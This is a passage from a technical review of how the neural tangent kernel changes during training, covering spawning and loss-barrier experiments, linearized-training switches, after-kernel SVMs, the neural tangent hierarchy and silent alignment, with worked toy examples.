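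Outside image classification, the kernel can take thousands of epochs to settle. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, trained 100 copies of a small network to recover a function that describes the inside of the proton from simulated measurements. The kernel changed by up to 6% per epoch at first and steadied only after about 20,000 epochs, whether or not they added noise to the data. But they used plain gradient descent on all the data, so each epoch was a single step, and their learning rate was 0.00001. They also measured change by the norm of the difference between successive kernels, which reflects scale as well as shape. For a vision transformer, *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* gives a settling time of 50 to 200 epochs out of 800, or 6% to 25% of the run.

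Researchers also disagree about whether the fast phase ends. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that the apparent break within the first five epochs comes from plotting on linear axes. It measured how well kernels taken from different points in training perform as classifiers. When performance and time were both plotted on logarithmic scales, the kernel improved at roughly the same rate through most of training.

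Linear axes could make a smooth slowdown look like a sudden break. If the kernel's speed falls as one over the elapsed time, the kernel turns as far between epochs 10 and 100 as between epochs 1 and 10. Its velocity, which is proportional to the square of the speed, falls to a ninth of its epoch-1 value by epoch 3 and a hundredth by epoch 10. On a linear plot of 200 epochs, this looks like a steep drop followed by a flat line, even though the slowdown follows the same rule throughout. It would also be hard to see on such a plot whether the velocity was constant between epochs 50 and 100 or fell fourfold.

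This objection applies to the idea of a sharp transition, but it does not affect the finding that the kernel rotates much faster per epoch at the start. It is also about how well the kernel classifies, which can improve steadily while the kernel's distance from earlier kernels follows some other curve.

### What else settles: the spawning experiment

The kernel slows down at about the same time as another property of training becomes fixed, namely which region of weight space the network will end up in. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test for this, often called spawning:

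1. Train a network for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, each with its own random order of the data and its own random crops and flips of the images.
3. Move in a straight line through weight space from one finished copy to the other, and measure the error of the network at points along the way.
4. Take the highest error on the line and subtract the average error of the two ends.

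The result is the barrier. For finished weights $w$ and $w'$ and an error or loss $R$, it is

$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}R\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\tfrac12\big(R(w)+R(w')\big).$$

If the barrier is near zero, the copies are linearly connected, and researchers say they lie in the same basin of the loss. A large barrier means the random order of the data led the copies to separate basins.

The two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ has such a barrier. It computes $2x$ both with $a=1$, $b=2$ and with $a=-1$, $b=-2$. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, and so is the output. If the target at $x=1$ is 2, half the squared error is 0 at both ends and 2 in the middle. The factor in front of the kernel, $a^2+b^2$, is 5 at both ends. Two networks can therefore have the same function and the same kernel and still have a barrier between them.

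Frankle and colleagues measured error at 30 evenly spaced points on each line, averaged over nine pairs of runs, and counted a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. When they copied the networks at initialization, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits. The next table shows how early in training the networks could be copied and still end up linearly connected, judged by test error.

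| Network | Data | Copies connected from | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 1,000 (epoch 2.6) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 2,000 (epoch 5.1) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later have less time left to drift apart, which could by itself shrink the barrier. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length run with the learning rate schedule restarted, whatever the value of $k$. The barriers were the same, so the barrier depends on the network's state at step $k$ rather than the training time remaining.

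The ImageNet rows suggest that "a few epochs" is not a general rule. ResNet-50 needed 18 passes through about 1.28 million images, or 23 million images, before the copies stayed together, while ResNet-20 needed 256,000 images. Fort and colleagues measured kernel velocities only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their two to three epochs may not carry over to datasets as large as ImageNet.

### The barrier and the kernel velocity fall together

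Fort and colleagues ran the spawning test and the kernel measurement on the same networks. For ResNet-20, the barrier between copies fell close to zero when they made the copies two to five epochs into training. Over the first epochs, the parent network's kernel velocity fell along with the barrier and levelled off once the barrier had disappeared. For the other architectures, their estimates of when the barrier disappears range from about epoch 1 to about epoch 10.

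They tracked two further quantities. One was which hidden units were on for each image. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs (off) and pass positive inputs through (on). A weight that feeds into an off unit has no effect on the output for that image, so the pattern of on and off units helps determine the tangent features. Like the kernel, this pattern changed quickly in the first epochs and slowly afterwards.

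The other quantity was the share of test images on which two finished copies gave different labels, scaled so that 1 means the two make unrelated errors. The later Fort and colleagues made the copies, the lower this value was. It kept falling after the barrier had disappeared but didn't reach zero, so entering a basin doesn't fully determine the function a network learns.

### Tiny perturbations

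In the spawning test, the copies train on different data from the moment they separate, so thousands of small random differences accumulate. In 2025, two groups instead gave both copies the same data in the same order, made one small change to the weights of one copy, and measured how far the copies drifted apart.

Zhou and colleagues used a change of size $10^{-7}$. In VGG-16, a change before iteration 2,500 led to a substantial barrier between the copies and made them often disagree on test images, while a later change had little effect. The barrier from an early change appeared only when they compared the copies after iteration 2,500. They call this early sensitivity the chaos effect, after physical systems in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

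In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) varied both the size and the timing of the nudge. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier at the end of training. The same nudges applied 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. That timing is close to the turning point Zhou and colleagues found for the same architecture, at 0.2% to 0.8% of training.

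But stability kept growing after that. Halfway through training, only very large nudges, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. The point at which a network settles into a basin therefore depends on the size of the nudge. For ResNet-20, it comes before 1% of training for a tiny nudge, at about 3% for ordinary randomness in the data, and after the halfway point for a very large nudge. This fits a gradual increase in stability better than a single abrupt change.

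A barrier can come from symmetry, as in the $abx$ example. In larger networks, the symmetry usually comes from the order of the hidden units. Reordering them along with their weights moves the network to another place in weight space without changing its function. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but this didn't lower the barrier. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar activations in their last block of layers, so the nudges appear to have produced networks that compute different things. A better matching method might still lower the barriers, though Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely.

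### Is the link causal?

If the kernel froze at the moment of copying, there would be no loss barrier between the two copies. With fixed tangent features, both copies are the same linear model with different weights. The usual losses are convex in the model's outputs, so for a linear model they are also convex in the weights. The loss at any point on the line between the copies therefore can't exceed the linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends.

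A missing barrier is weak evidence that features have frozen, because in Fort and colleagues' data the kernel kept moving at a steady velocity after the barrier had gone. Training a linear model on the kernel taken from the point where the barrier disappears is a much stricter test.

Fort and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation. Within one run, any two quantities that fall steeply in the first epochs and then flatten out will track each other closely, so a comparison across networks is more informative. Zhou and colleagues' two networks have turning points at very different iterations, and the kernel's transition lines up with sensitivity to a nudge. This supports a link better than two falling curves in a single run, though the comparison covers only two networks.

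Results are less consistent across labs. In Frankle and colleagues' spawning test, VGG-16 becomes stable at iteration 1,000 and ResNet-20 at 2,000. Zhou and colleagues' turning points put ResNet-20 first, at 100 to 500, and VGG-16 at 2,500. The training recipes are similar, though not necessarily identical. If a single event fixed both the kernel and the basin, the order should be the same.

To show that the kernel's speed of change affects the barrier, an experiment would have to alter that speed, keep as much else as possible fixed, and see whether the barrier changes. None of these studies did that. Kwok and colleagues came closest by changing the training recipe and measuring stability. A longer warmup (the period when the learning rate gradually rises), a batch four times as large, and a wider, shallower network with about the same number of weights each made training more stable, while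 Adam and weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) made it less stable. The wide, shallow network was the most stable of these. Combining it with the longer warmup improved stability further, but a small perturbation at initialization still produced a barrier.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the wide network is more stable because it trains more like an infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays fixed. But they didn't measure the kernel. Each of their changes also affects the size or noise of the training steps, or the shape of the loss, and any of these could slow the kernel and remove the barrier without one effect causing the other.

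## Can the rest of training be replaced by a linear fit?

Loo and colleagues concluded from their kernel measurements that after a few epochs a network spends the rest of training "performing linear classification on this feature set". If the network uses its epoch 5 kernel for the rest of training, a researcher should be able to stop ordinary training there, fit a linear model to the checkpoint's tangent features, and get a classifier about as accurate as the finished network.

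Replacing the rest of training with a linear fit is a stricter test than measuring the kernel distance, because a linear model built on the wrong small-eigenvalue directions should classify worse even when the distance is tiny.

### The switching experiment

Fort and colleagues ran the experiment on ResNet-20 in 2020, and Loo and colleagues extended it to ResNet-18. The procedure is:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way and stop at some epoch $t$, the switch epoch.
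2. Replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the weights at that point.
3. Train this linear model on the same images for a fixed number of further epochs, 200 in the earlier study and 100 in the later one.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images.
5. Repeat for many values of $t$, and compare the results with the network that ordinary training produces.

Switching to linearized training at epoch 0 gives a linear model on the random initial kernel. Switching later gives the network more time to shape the kernel before it freezes. Linearized training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, so the experiment tests the two-stage account and doesn't offer a more efficient way to train a classifier.

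The plain version inherits two things from the checkpoint, its predictions and its tangent features. Centred training drops the predictions:

$$f_{\text{cen}}(x;w)=\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Training starts at $w=w_0$, where this model outputs zero for every image, so the epochs before the switch can help only through the features they produced. A third variant continues to train the real network from the checkpoint at a very low learning rate.

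| After the switch | Predictions at the start | Tangent features | What the variant isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized training | the checkpoint's | frozen | whether later training needs the kernel to change |
| Centred training | zero for every image | frozen | how good the tangent features are by themselves |
| Full network, very low learning rate | the checkpoint's | free to change | how much the linear model loses by ignoring curvature, when both take small steps |

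Curvature here means the nonlinear change in the network's output as its weights change, which the first-order Taylor expansion leaves out. Fort and colleagues ran the linearized and low-learning-rate variants, and Loo and colleagues ran the linearized and centred ones.

### Why a late switch looks good

Suppose the switch comes at the very end of training, when the network has fitted its training images. The linear model starts with the finished network's predictions, so its residuals $r$ are close to zero. Its outputs change at the rate $-K\,r$, so they hardly change. The linear model then scores about the same as the network, even if its tangent features are replaced with random vectors.

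Loo and colleagues measured how soon this happens. They split the linear model's output into the checkpoint's prediction $f_0$ and the correction $\Delta f$ that linearized training adds, and computed

$$\frac{\|\Delta f\|^2}{\|f_0\|^2}$$

on the test images. The ratio peaked for switches around epochs 10 to 15 and was very small by epoch 30, by which time, they say, the network had essentially fitted the dataset. The ratio uses squared lengths, so a value of 0.01 means that the correction is a tenth as long as the prediction it corrects. A small correction can still change the label of an image on which two classes are nearly tied. But for a switch after epoch 30, almost all of the linear model's accuracy is inherited.

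For squared loss, a formula gives the exact difference between linearized and centred training. Write $K$ for the kernel matrix of the training images, $k(x)$ for the kernel values between those images and a new image $x$, $y$ for the targets and $f_0(X)$ for the checkpoint's predictions on the training images. If $K$ is invertible and training runs to convergence, then

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad f_{\text{cen}}(x)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}y.$$

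Linearized training fits the checkpoint's errors, while centred training fits the labels from scratch. Subtracting the centred prediction on $x$ from the linearized one leaves $f_0(x)-k(x)^\top K^{-1}f_0(X)$, the part of the checkpoint's prediction on $x$ that the kernel can't reconstruct from the checkpoint's predictions on the training images.

Centring doesn't remove the problem completely. The tangent features include the activations of the last hidden layer, and the checkpoint's output is a linear function of those activations. A centred model can therefore reproduce the checkpoint exactly by setting the change in each last-layer weight to that weight's current value and leaving all the other weights alone. By the end of training, the last hidden layer has largely separated the classes, so a linear model can easily classify from its activations. High accuracy from a late centred switch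 shows that the features are good by then, but not that the network reached its own accuracy by fitting a linear model to them. Testing that requires switching early, while the network still has a lot to learn.

### The learned kernel against the initial one

In Fort and colleagues' experiment, the parent network trained at a constant learning rate of 0.1. After each switch, the linear model trained at 0.001, the best rate in a small search between 0.0001 and 0.1.

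Switching to the linear model after 3 to 4 epochs cut the test error at least threefold compared with switching at initialization. The improvement began before the end of the first epoch. With switches after epoch 4, the error kept falling but more slowly, and the linear model didn't match the network's error at epoch 200 until the switch came somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 (15% to 45% of the run). In 2025 Zhou and colleagues also found that switching later generally gives higher accuracy.

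The threefold drop reflects both the features and the predictions the network learned in its first four epochs, because a linearized model started at epoch 4 begins with both. Linearized training can't separate their contributions.

Two details of the protocol favour the linear model. For each switch epoch, Fort and colleagues reported the linear model's lowest test error during training, but in practice nobody could use test error to choose when to stop. This can't explain a threefold difference, but it could make the linear model appear to match the full network somewhat earlier than it really does. The linear model also seems to be compared with the parent network at epoch 200, when the parent's learning rate was still 0.1. ResNet-20 usually reaches a lower error after its learning rate is cut, so this parent is easier to match than a well-tuned network.

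The linear model also trains for only 200 epochs, and it fits the components of the labels along small eigenvalues very slowly. Its error when training stops may therefore be higher than the kernel's error after a complete fit.

### The comparison at a low learning rate

The switch both freezes the kernel and cuts the learning rate a hundredfold. To separate the two effects, Fort and colleagues continued training the real network from the same checkpoints at a learning rate of 0.001 until it converged, which took about 1,000 epochs. They averaged two runs for each checkpoint.

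The real network outperformed the linear model only when the switch happened in the first few epochs. Its advantage disappeared at about the same switch epoch as the error barrier between copies of the network. Fort and colleagues saw the same relationship in a ResNet-20 without batch normalization, trained with Adam. After the first few epochs, a ResNet-20 that takes small steps is about as accurate at the end of training as a linear model built on its current tangent features.

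This supports the two-stage account less than it might seem to. For switches between about epoch 5 and epoch 30, the linear model and the low-rate network do about equally well. But the linear model does worse than the parent that kept training at a learning rate of 0.1, so the low-rate network must too. Large steps after epoch 5 therefore still brought a gain that neither alternative could match. They most likely did so by improving the kernel, since the linear model does better the later it takes over.

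Whether the features can be treated as fixed at epoch 5 depends on the learning rate used afterward. If it drops a hundredfold, training with the kernel frozen performs almost as well as full training, but if training continues as usual, the frozen kernel performs worse.

In the same study, Fort and colleagues also trained a second-order Taylor expansion, which includes the curvature at the checkpoint, for ResNet-20 without batch normalization. It had a lower error than the first-order model no matter when in training they switched to the expansion. The extra term should have added little if training were linear after the first few epochs. The curves for the two models had the same shape, though, with a sharp improvement that started at a particular early epoch.

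Fort and colleagues also tested linearity without training a linearized network. They took a parent network and two copies of it trained to completion, and mapped the test error over the plane in weight space that passes through all three. They then drew the same map using the Taylor expansion around the parent, and again using the expansion around one of the copies. The expansion's map roughly matched the true one when they made the copies late enough for both to end in the same basin, but not when they made them earlier. Each plane covers two dimensions out of 270,000, but it extends as far as the network travelled during training.

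### Training on the tangent features alone

Loo and colleagues used centred training to measure how good the kernel is without the inherited predictions. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, a centred model reached 34.1% with the initial kernel and 85.1% with the kernel after 100 epochs of ordinary training. The results varied by about one percentage point between runs. Both models start from zero outputs, so the 51-point difference comes entirely from the change in the tangent features.

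It is less clear how close 85.1% comes to the ordinary network's accuracy, because Loo and colleagues plot that accuracy but don't state it in the text. A ResNet-18 typically reaches 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10 when trained with the usual random crops and flips, and several points less without them. The centred model is therefore probably a few points behind the full network, and possibly as many as ten. The 81.6% that Loo and colleagues list for a full network isn't a fair comparison, because they trained that network adversarially, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

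If the centred model does fall short, the gap comes from the solution that 100 epochs of training from zero found, not from the model's features. With those features, it could have reproduced the finished network exactly through the last-layer weights. Loo and colleagues list the lack of tuning for linearized training as a limitation of their study.

One experiment compares a frozen kernel with a moving kernel on equal terms. It starts from a checkpoint at epoch 10, subtracts the checkpoint's predictions, and then trains on ordinary images in several ways. The checkpoint came from adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary run.

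| Training after epoch 10 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Kernel distance from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None (the checkpoint itself) | 78.3% | – |
| Centred linear model | 81.7% | 0 |
| Full network, learning rate 0.0001 | 82.1% | 0.014 |
| Full network, learning rate 0.01 | 82.2% | 0.029 |

The three trained models differ in accuracy by less than the variation between runs. The full network's kernel rotated by about 10 degrees at the lower rate and 14 degrees at the higher one, but neither change measurably improved accuracy. The models did differ in how robust they were to altered images. Here, a linear fit could replace the rest of training after ten epochs of ordinary-length training, at least for accuracy.

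All of these runs froze the batch normalization averages at the switch. When Loo and colleagues let the averages change, accuracy fell to between 31% and 52%, even for the centred model. Someone who replicates the experiment without freezing the averages could wrongly conclude that the tangent features are poor.

### The after-kernel

A cleaner way to evaluate a kernel is to fit a linear classifier to it completely, so that the result doesn't depend on the number of epochs or the learning rate of the linear stage. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) does this with a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which picks the linear classifier with the widest gap between the two classes among all those that get every training example right. The SVM uses nothing from the network except the kernel, so it is in effect a centred test run to convergence.

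Long used three small two-class tasks: telling 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 among handwritten digits, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Long trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network similar to VGG, each with about 100,000 weights, and a wider convolutional network with about a million. Long extracted kernels after 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 200 epochs and averaged all results over ten runs.

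For the fully connected network on digits and the convolutional network on cats and dogs, the trained kernel gave a much lower test error than the initial one, and most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good, so there was little room to improve.

For much of training, the SVM on the current kernel had considerably lower test error than the network that supplied the kernel, though the network later caught up. Long summarizes this as "the kernel is learned first, and then the network." The two-stage account predicts this order, and the inherited-predictions problem can't have produced it, because the SVM inherits no predictions.

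There is also a theoretical reason to expect the network to catch up, since under certain conditions a network trained to convergence becomes equivalent to a hard-margin SVM on its own final kernel. These conditions evidently don't always hold in practice. On the 3-against-8 task, Long found that the SVM still had the lower test error after the network had fitted its training data almost perfectly.

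The same study contains evidence against a strict freeze. Long measured how similar the tangent features of a test image are to those of a slightly shifted, rotated or zoomed copy. This similarity is the kernel value between the two images divided by the lengths of their feature vectors. It jumped after one epoch and then declined as training went on, so the kernel was still changing after the SVM's accuracy had mostly settled. Long was surprised by the decline and offered no explanation for it.

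Long then repeated the SVM fit with only the last hidden layer's activations. In most cases these did nearly as well as the full set of tangent features. On cats and dogs, the full set was better for a while, and then the activations caught up. For 5 against 6 with the convolutional network, the full set stayed clearly ahead. Tangent features therefore seem to have the largest advantage over ordinary activations partway through training, while the last layer is still catching up with the earlier ones.

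The kernel also depends on how the network was trained, not only on how well it fits. In one experiment, Long trained networks at different learning rates until each reached the same low training loss. The SVM on the resulting kernel generally had lower test error when the learning rate was higher. This agrees with the gap Fort and colleagues found between large-step and small-step training.

### Equal accuracy doesn't mean the same function

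All the results so far compare accuracies, but two classifiers can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) also identifies tasks on which networks do worse than their own linearized versions because of how nonlinear training proceeds. A linear model and a network could therefore reach the same accuracy by coincidence, with different solutions.

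Loo and colleagues compared the functions more directly. They slightly altered the test images to fool each classifier, then measured how badly those images also fooled the fully trained network. They scaled the result so that 0 means harmless and 1 means as harmful as images designed to fool the trained network itself.

Images designed against the linearized models transferred about as well as those designed against the ordinary network at the same switch epoch. Images designed against the centred models were far less effective. Loo and colleagues took this to suggest that the final network may not use the same features as the kernel. The linearized models have an advantage because they contain the checkpoint's predictions. The test also covers only tiny worst-case changes, so the centred models may agree with the network on most unaltered photographs. But the result undermines the idea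 that a linear fit to the learned kernel recreates the finished network.

The weights a linear model learns can also be useless in the original network. Fort and colleagues ran the switching experiment on a wide residual network, then copied the linear model's trained weights back into the original network. The linear model improved with later switches, as in ResNet-20, but the original network with those weights didn't improve at all.

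*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) describes the same effect in a network trained to approximate a function. As the parameters moved toward the linear model's solution, the linear model's loss fell steadily. The real network's loss fell slightly for very small steps, but for larger steps it no longer matched the linear model's loss.

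A linear model can fit a target exactly even when the same weight changes make the real network worse, as the network $f(x)=abx$ shows. At $a=1$, $b=2$ it outputs 2 for $x=1$, and the linear model around that point outputs $2+2\Delta a+\Delta b$. To reach a target of 3, gradient descent on the linear model moves the weights by $(0.4,\,0.2)$. With the same changes, the real network outputs 3.08. To reach a target of 20, the weights move by $(7.2,\,3.6)$. The linear model then outputs exactly 20, but the real network outputs $8.2\times5.6\approx45.9$, which is further from the target than its initial output of 2. The linear model is still a valid classifier on the checkpoint's features, but it doesn't predict where the network's own weights will go.

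### From which epoch is the linear reading justified?

Loo and colleagues found that the kernel comes close to its final state by about epoch 30. By then, the linear correction is very small because the network has already fitted most of the data, so a linear stage that began after the kernel settled would have almost nothing left to fit. Most of the fitting must happen while the kernel is still changing, which means the two stages overlap. Loo and colleagues conjecture that the changeover comes at epochs 10 to 15, when the linear correction peaks, but by their own criterion the kernel has not yet settled at that point.

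The strongest evidence for an earlier date concerns the kernel's quality. In both ResNet-20 and Long's small networks, most of the improvement over the initial kernel happens within three to four epochs, and the SVM results confirm that it comes from the features. In the ResNet-20 runs, however, freezing the kernel lowered accuracy relative to the full 200-epoch run until the freezing point reached somewhere between epochs 30 and 90.

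For small image classifiers under ordinary training, "linear classification on fixed features" is therefore a reasonable description of the accuracy gained after roughly the first 15% to 45% of the run. The kernel velocity levels off in the second or third epoch, but the description starts to apply at least ten times later than that. If the learning rate drops sharply at about epoch 5, the description does hold from that point, because small steps barely change the kernel.

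## Why does the kernel change most at the start?

In Fort and colleagues' ResNet-20 and in Long's small networks, the kernel improved most during the first few epochs. This is partly because, by the chain rule, the kernel's rate of change depends on the residuals, which shrink as the network fits the data. If the starting weights are small, the kernel can also align with the task before the predictions have changed much.

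### The kernel's equation of motion

As the weights move, the tangent features of an input $x$ change at a rate that depends on $H(x)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Inserting the gradient-flow equation for the weights gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla f(x)=H(x)\,\frac{dw}{dt}=-\sum_j r_j\,H(x)\,\nabla f(x_j).$$

The kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, so the product rule gives

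$$\frac{dK(x,x')}{dt}=-\sum_j K_3(x,x',x_j)\,r_j,$$

$$K_3(x,x',x_j)=\nabla f(x')^\top H(x)\,\nabla f(x_j)+\nabla f(x)^\top H(x')\,\nabla f(x_j).$$

The third-order kernel $K_3$ takes three inputs, $x$, $x'$ and $x_j$, and measures how much a training step on $x_j$ changes the kernel value between $x$ and $x'$. The equation for the kernel's change has the same form as the one for the predictions, $df/dt=-K\,r$, with $K$ in place of $f$ and $K_3$ in place of $K$.

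Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived this equation for fully connected networks with smooth activations and squared loss. They call the equations a hierarchy because $K_3$ changes at a rate given by a fourth-order kernel times the residuals, and so on without end. *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy (NTH)* (2020) derives the same equations for residual networks. To make the system solvable, Huang and Yau held the kernel of some high order constant. They proved that in wide networks, where the higher-order kernels are small, the solution of this simplified system stays close to the true kernel for a limited time.

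In the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$, with $x=1$, the third-order kernel is $4ab$, or four times the output. At $a=1$, $b=2$ and a target of 3, the residual is $-1$ and the kernel grows at a rate of 8. A step with learning rate 0.1 should raise the kernel by about 0.8, and the actual rise is 0.85.

The hierarchy ends early in this network because the output and the kernel together determine everything that follows. This is not true of most networks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that two settings of the weights can give the same predictions and the same kernel, yet cause the kernel to change differently afterwards.

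### As the residuals shrink, so does the drive

Every term in the kernel's equation contains a residual. If the network fits all its training examples exactly, the kernel stops.

The measured velocity falls faster than the residuals because, on a smooth path, it is proportional to the square of the kernel's speed. If the residuals shrink to a third of their original size while $K_3$ stays the same, the velocity falls to a ninth. Quick early progress is therefore enough to produce a steep early drop in velocity, and residual networks typically classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly within three epochs.

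However, the equation doesn't prove that the kernel must slow down, because $K_3$ depends on the weights and can grow while the residuals shrink. Shrinking residuals also don't explain why the kernel kept drifting at a constant velocity in Fort and colleagues' run at a constant learning rate.

### What can keep the kernel moving

Large residuals are not enough to move the kernel, because the gradients from different examples can cancel. A network too small to fit its data can reach a minimum of the loss where this happens. Under gradient flow on all the data, the weights then stop changing, and so does the kernel. With random batches, the gradients no longer fully cancel because each batch contains only some of the examples, so the weights and kernel keep fluctuating.

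Data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, has a similar effect. A network that has fitted every image so far will usually still have some error on a new crop.

**Gradient noise.** Zhang and colleagues argue that noise makes the kernel fluctuate and also favours kernels whose fastest-learning directions are the ones that the most weight settings can produce. This effect grows with the noise, so gradient flow, which has no noise, does not capture it. The derivation assumes squared loss and noise of equal strength in all directions, as when a researcher adds large random errors to the labels. With noise from random batches, by contrast, each example contributes in proportion to its residual, so the noise dies away as the network fits its data.

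**Weight decay.** In a ReLU network with $L$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ and the kernel by $\alpha^{2L-2}$. Weight decay at rate $\lambda$ therefore adds the term $-(2L-2)\lambda K$ to the kernel's equation. This term shrinks the kernel without changing its direction, so it doesn't affect the kernel distance. But weight decay also shrinks the outputs, which makes the residuals grow again, and these can change the kernel's direction.

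### A kernel that turns before the loss falls

In a two-layer linear network, the kernel can settle early, while most of the loss remains. When training starts from small weights, the hidden layer soon behaves like a single unit. The network's outputs are then $cv$, where the number $c$ is the output weight and the vector $v$ contains the unit's activation on each training input. Jiang and colleagues write the kernel as $c^2X^\top X+vv^\top$, where $X^\top X$ contains the inner products between inputs.

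Take two whitened inputs, which here means that they are perpendicular and of length one. (In general, whitening rescales the data to vary equally in every direction.) Then

$$K=c^2I+vv^\top,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=v\cdot(y-cv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=c\,(y-cv).$$

Let the labels be $y=(1,0)$ and start from $c=0.1$ and $v=(0,0.1)$, so that $v$ is perpendicular to $y$. These equations have an exact solution:

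$$c=0.1\,G\cosh t,\qquad v=0.1\,G\,(\sinh t,\,1),\qquad G=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.01t+0.005\sinh 2t}}.$$

The length of $v$ always equals $c$, so the kernel is $c^2$ times a matrix that depends only on the direction of $v$. Training ends at $c=1$, $v=(1,0)$, where the kernel is $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The distance to this final kernel is $0.2/\cosh^2t$.

| Time | Distance to the final kernel | Kernel's size, relative to the end | Loss remaining |
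|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.084 | 2% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.014 | 12% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 50% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 88% | 2% |

By $t=2$, the angle between the vector $v$ and the labels has fallen from 90 degrees to 15, and the kernel has nearly its final shape, though more than three quarters of the loss remains. After that, the kernel mostly grows in scale.

The vector $v$ turns before the predictions change much because the starting weights are small. Initially, $v$ has length 0.1 and moves at a rate of about 0.1, so it can turn a long way in one unit of time. The predictions change at a rate given by the kernel, whose entries are only about 0.01. Halving the weights halves both the length and the speed of $v$, so it turns as fast as before, but the predictions change only a quarter as fast.

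The factor $G$ is the only part of the solution that changes shape with the starting size, and it cancels out of the direction of $v$. The distance therefore follows the same curve whether $c$ and the length of $v$ both start at 0.01 or both start at 1. If they start at 0.01, 99.7% of the loss remains at $t=2$, when the distance is 0.014. If they start at 1, only 22% of the loss remains by $t=1$, when the distance is 0.084, so the kernel turns while the network is fitting the labels.

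### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment, because the kernel aligns with the task while the loss has barely moved. They proved that if the kernel turns only while it is very small, and afterwards changes only in scale, then the trained network equals a kernel machine that uses the final kernel. The proof assumes squared loss and goes as follows:

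1. Until some time $\tau$, the kernel has a tiny overall size $\varepsilon$ and can turn freely. The predictions change at the rate $-K\,r$, so by time $\tau$ they have moved by an amount of order $\varepsilon\tau$ at most.
2. After $\tau$, the kernel is a fixed matrix $K_\infty$ multiplied by a growing number $g(t)$. The residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda h(t)}$, where $h(t)$ is the integral of $g$ since $\tau$. Growth in scale therefore only speeds up the clock.
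3. The network therefore ends with the predictions that linearized training would reach from the network's initial outputs if it used the kernel $K_\infty$, up to an error of order $\varepsilon\tau$.

When the starting weights are small, the initial outputs and the error are both negligible, so the trained network's outputs are approximately those of centred training to convergence on the after-kernel. This is the purest form of the two-stage account, and it holds even though the kernel changes substantially during training.

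The theorem assumes the kernel's behaviour. Atanasov and colleagues also derived that behaviour for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and small random initial weights, though they describe the derivation as favouring transparency over rigour. If $s$ is the strength of the target and $\sigma$ is the scale of the initial weights, the kernel aligns after about $1/s$ and the loss falls after about $\log(s/\sigma^2)/s$. Smaller initial weights therefore delay the fall in the loss but not the alignment.

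In linear networks with three or more layers, the time the kernel takes to align and the time the loss takes to fall grow in the same proportion as the initialization scale $\sigma$ shrinks, so starting with smaller weights doesn't increase the ratio between them. In simulations, the kernel still aligned before the loss had halved.

A linear network is a poor test of the kernel-machine claim because the kernel from any point in its training would lead to the same final function, so the evidence for the claim comes from networks with nonlinear activations. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel aligned with the labels by about $t=50$, but its scale and the loss began to change only at about $t=300$. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's outputs on test images well, while regression with the initial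 kernel did not. They saw similar signs in a wide residual network, but trained it on only 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001.

Later proofs cover more general settings. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) starts from a random first layer and lets the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, so the network has many directions to learn at once. As the initial scale $\rho$ goes to zero, the directions align within a time that doesn't depend on $\rho$, while the loss starts to fall only after a time proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves early alignment in a ReLU network that learns a linear target. With small initial weights, the hidden units come within a fixed angle of the target direction after a number of steps inversely proportional to the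 product of the learning rate and the target's size.

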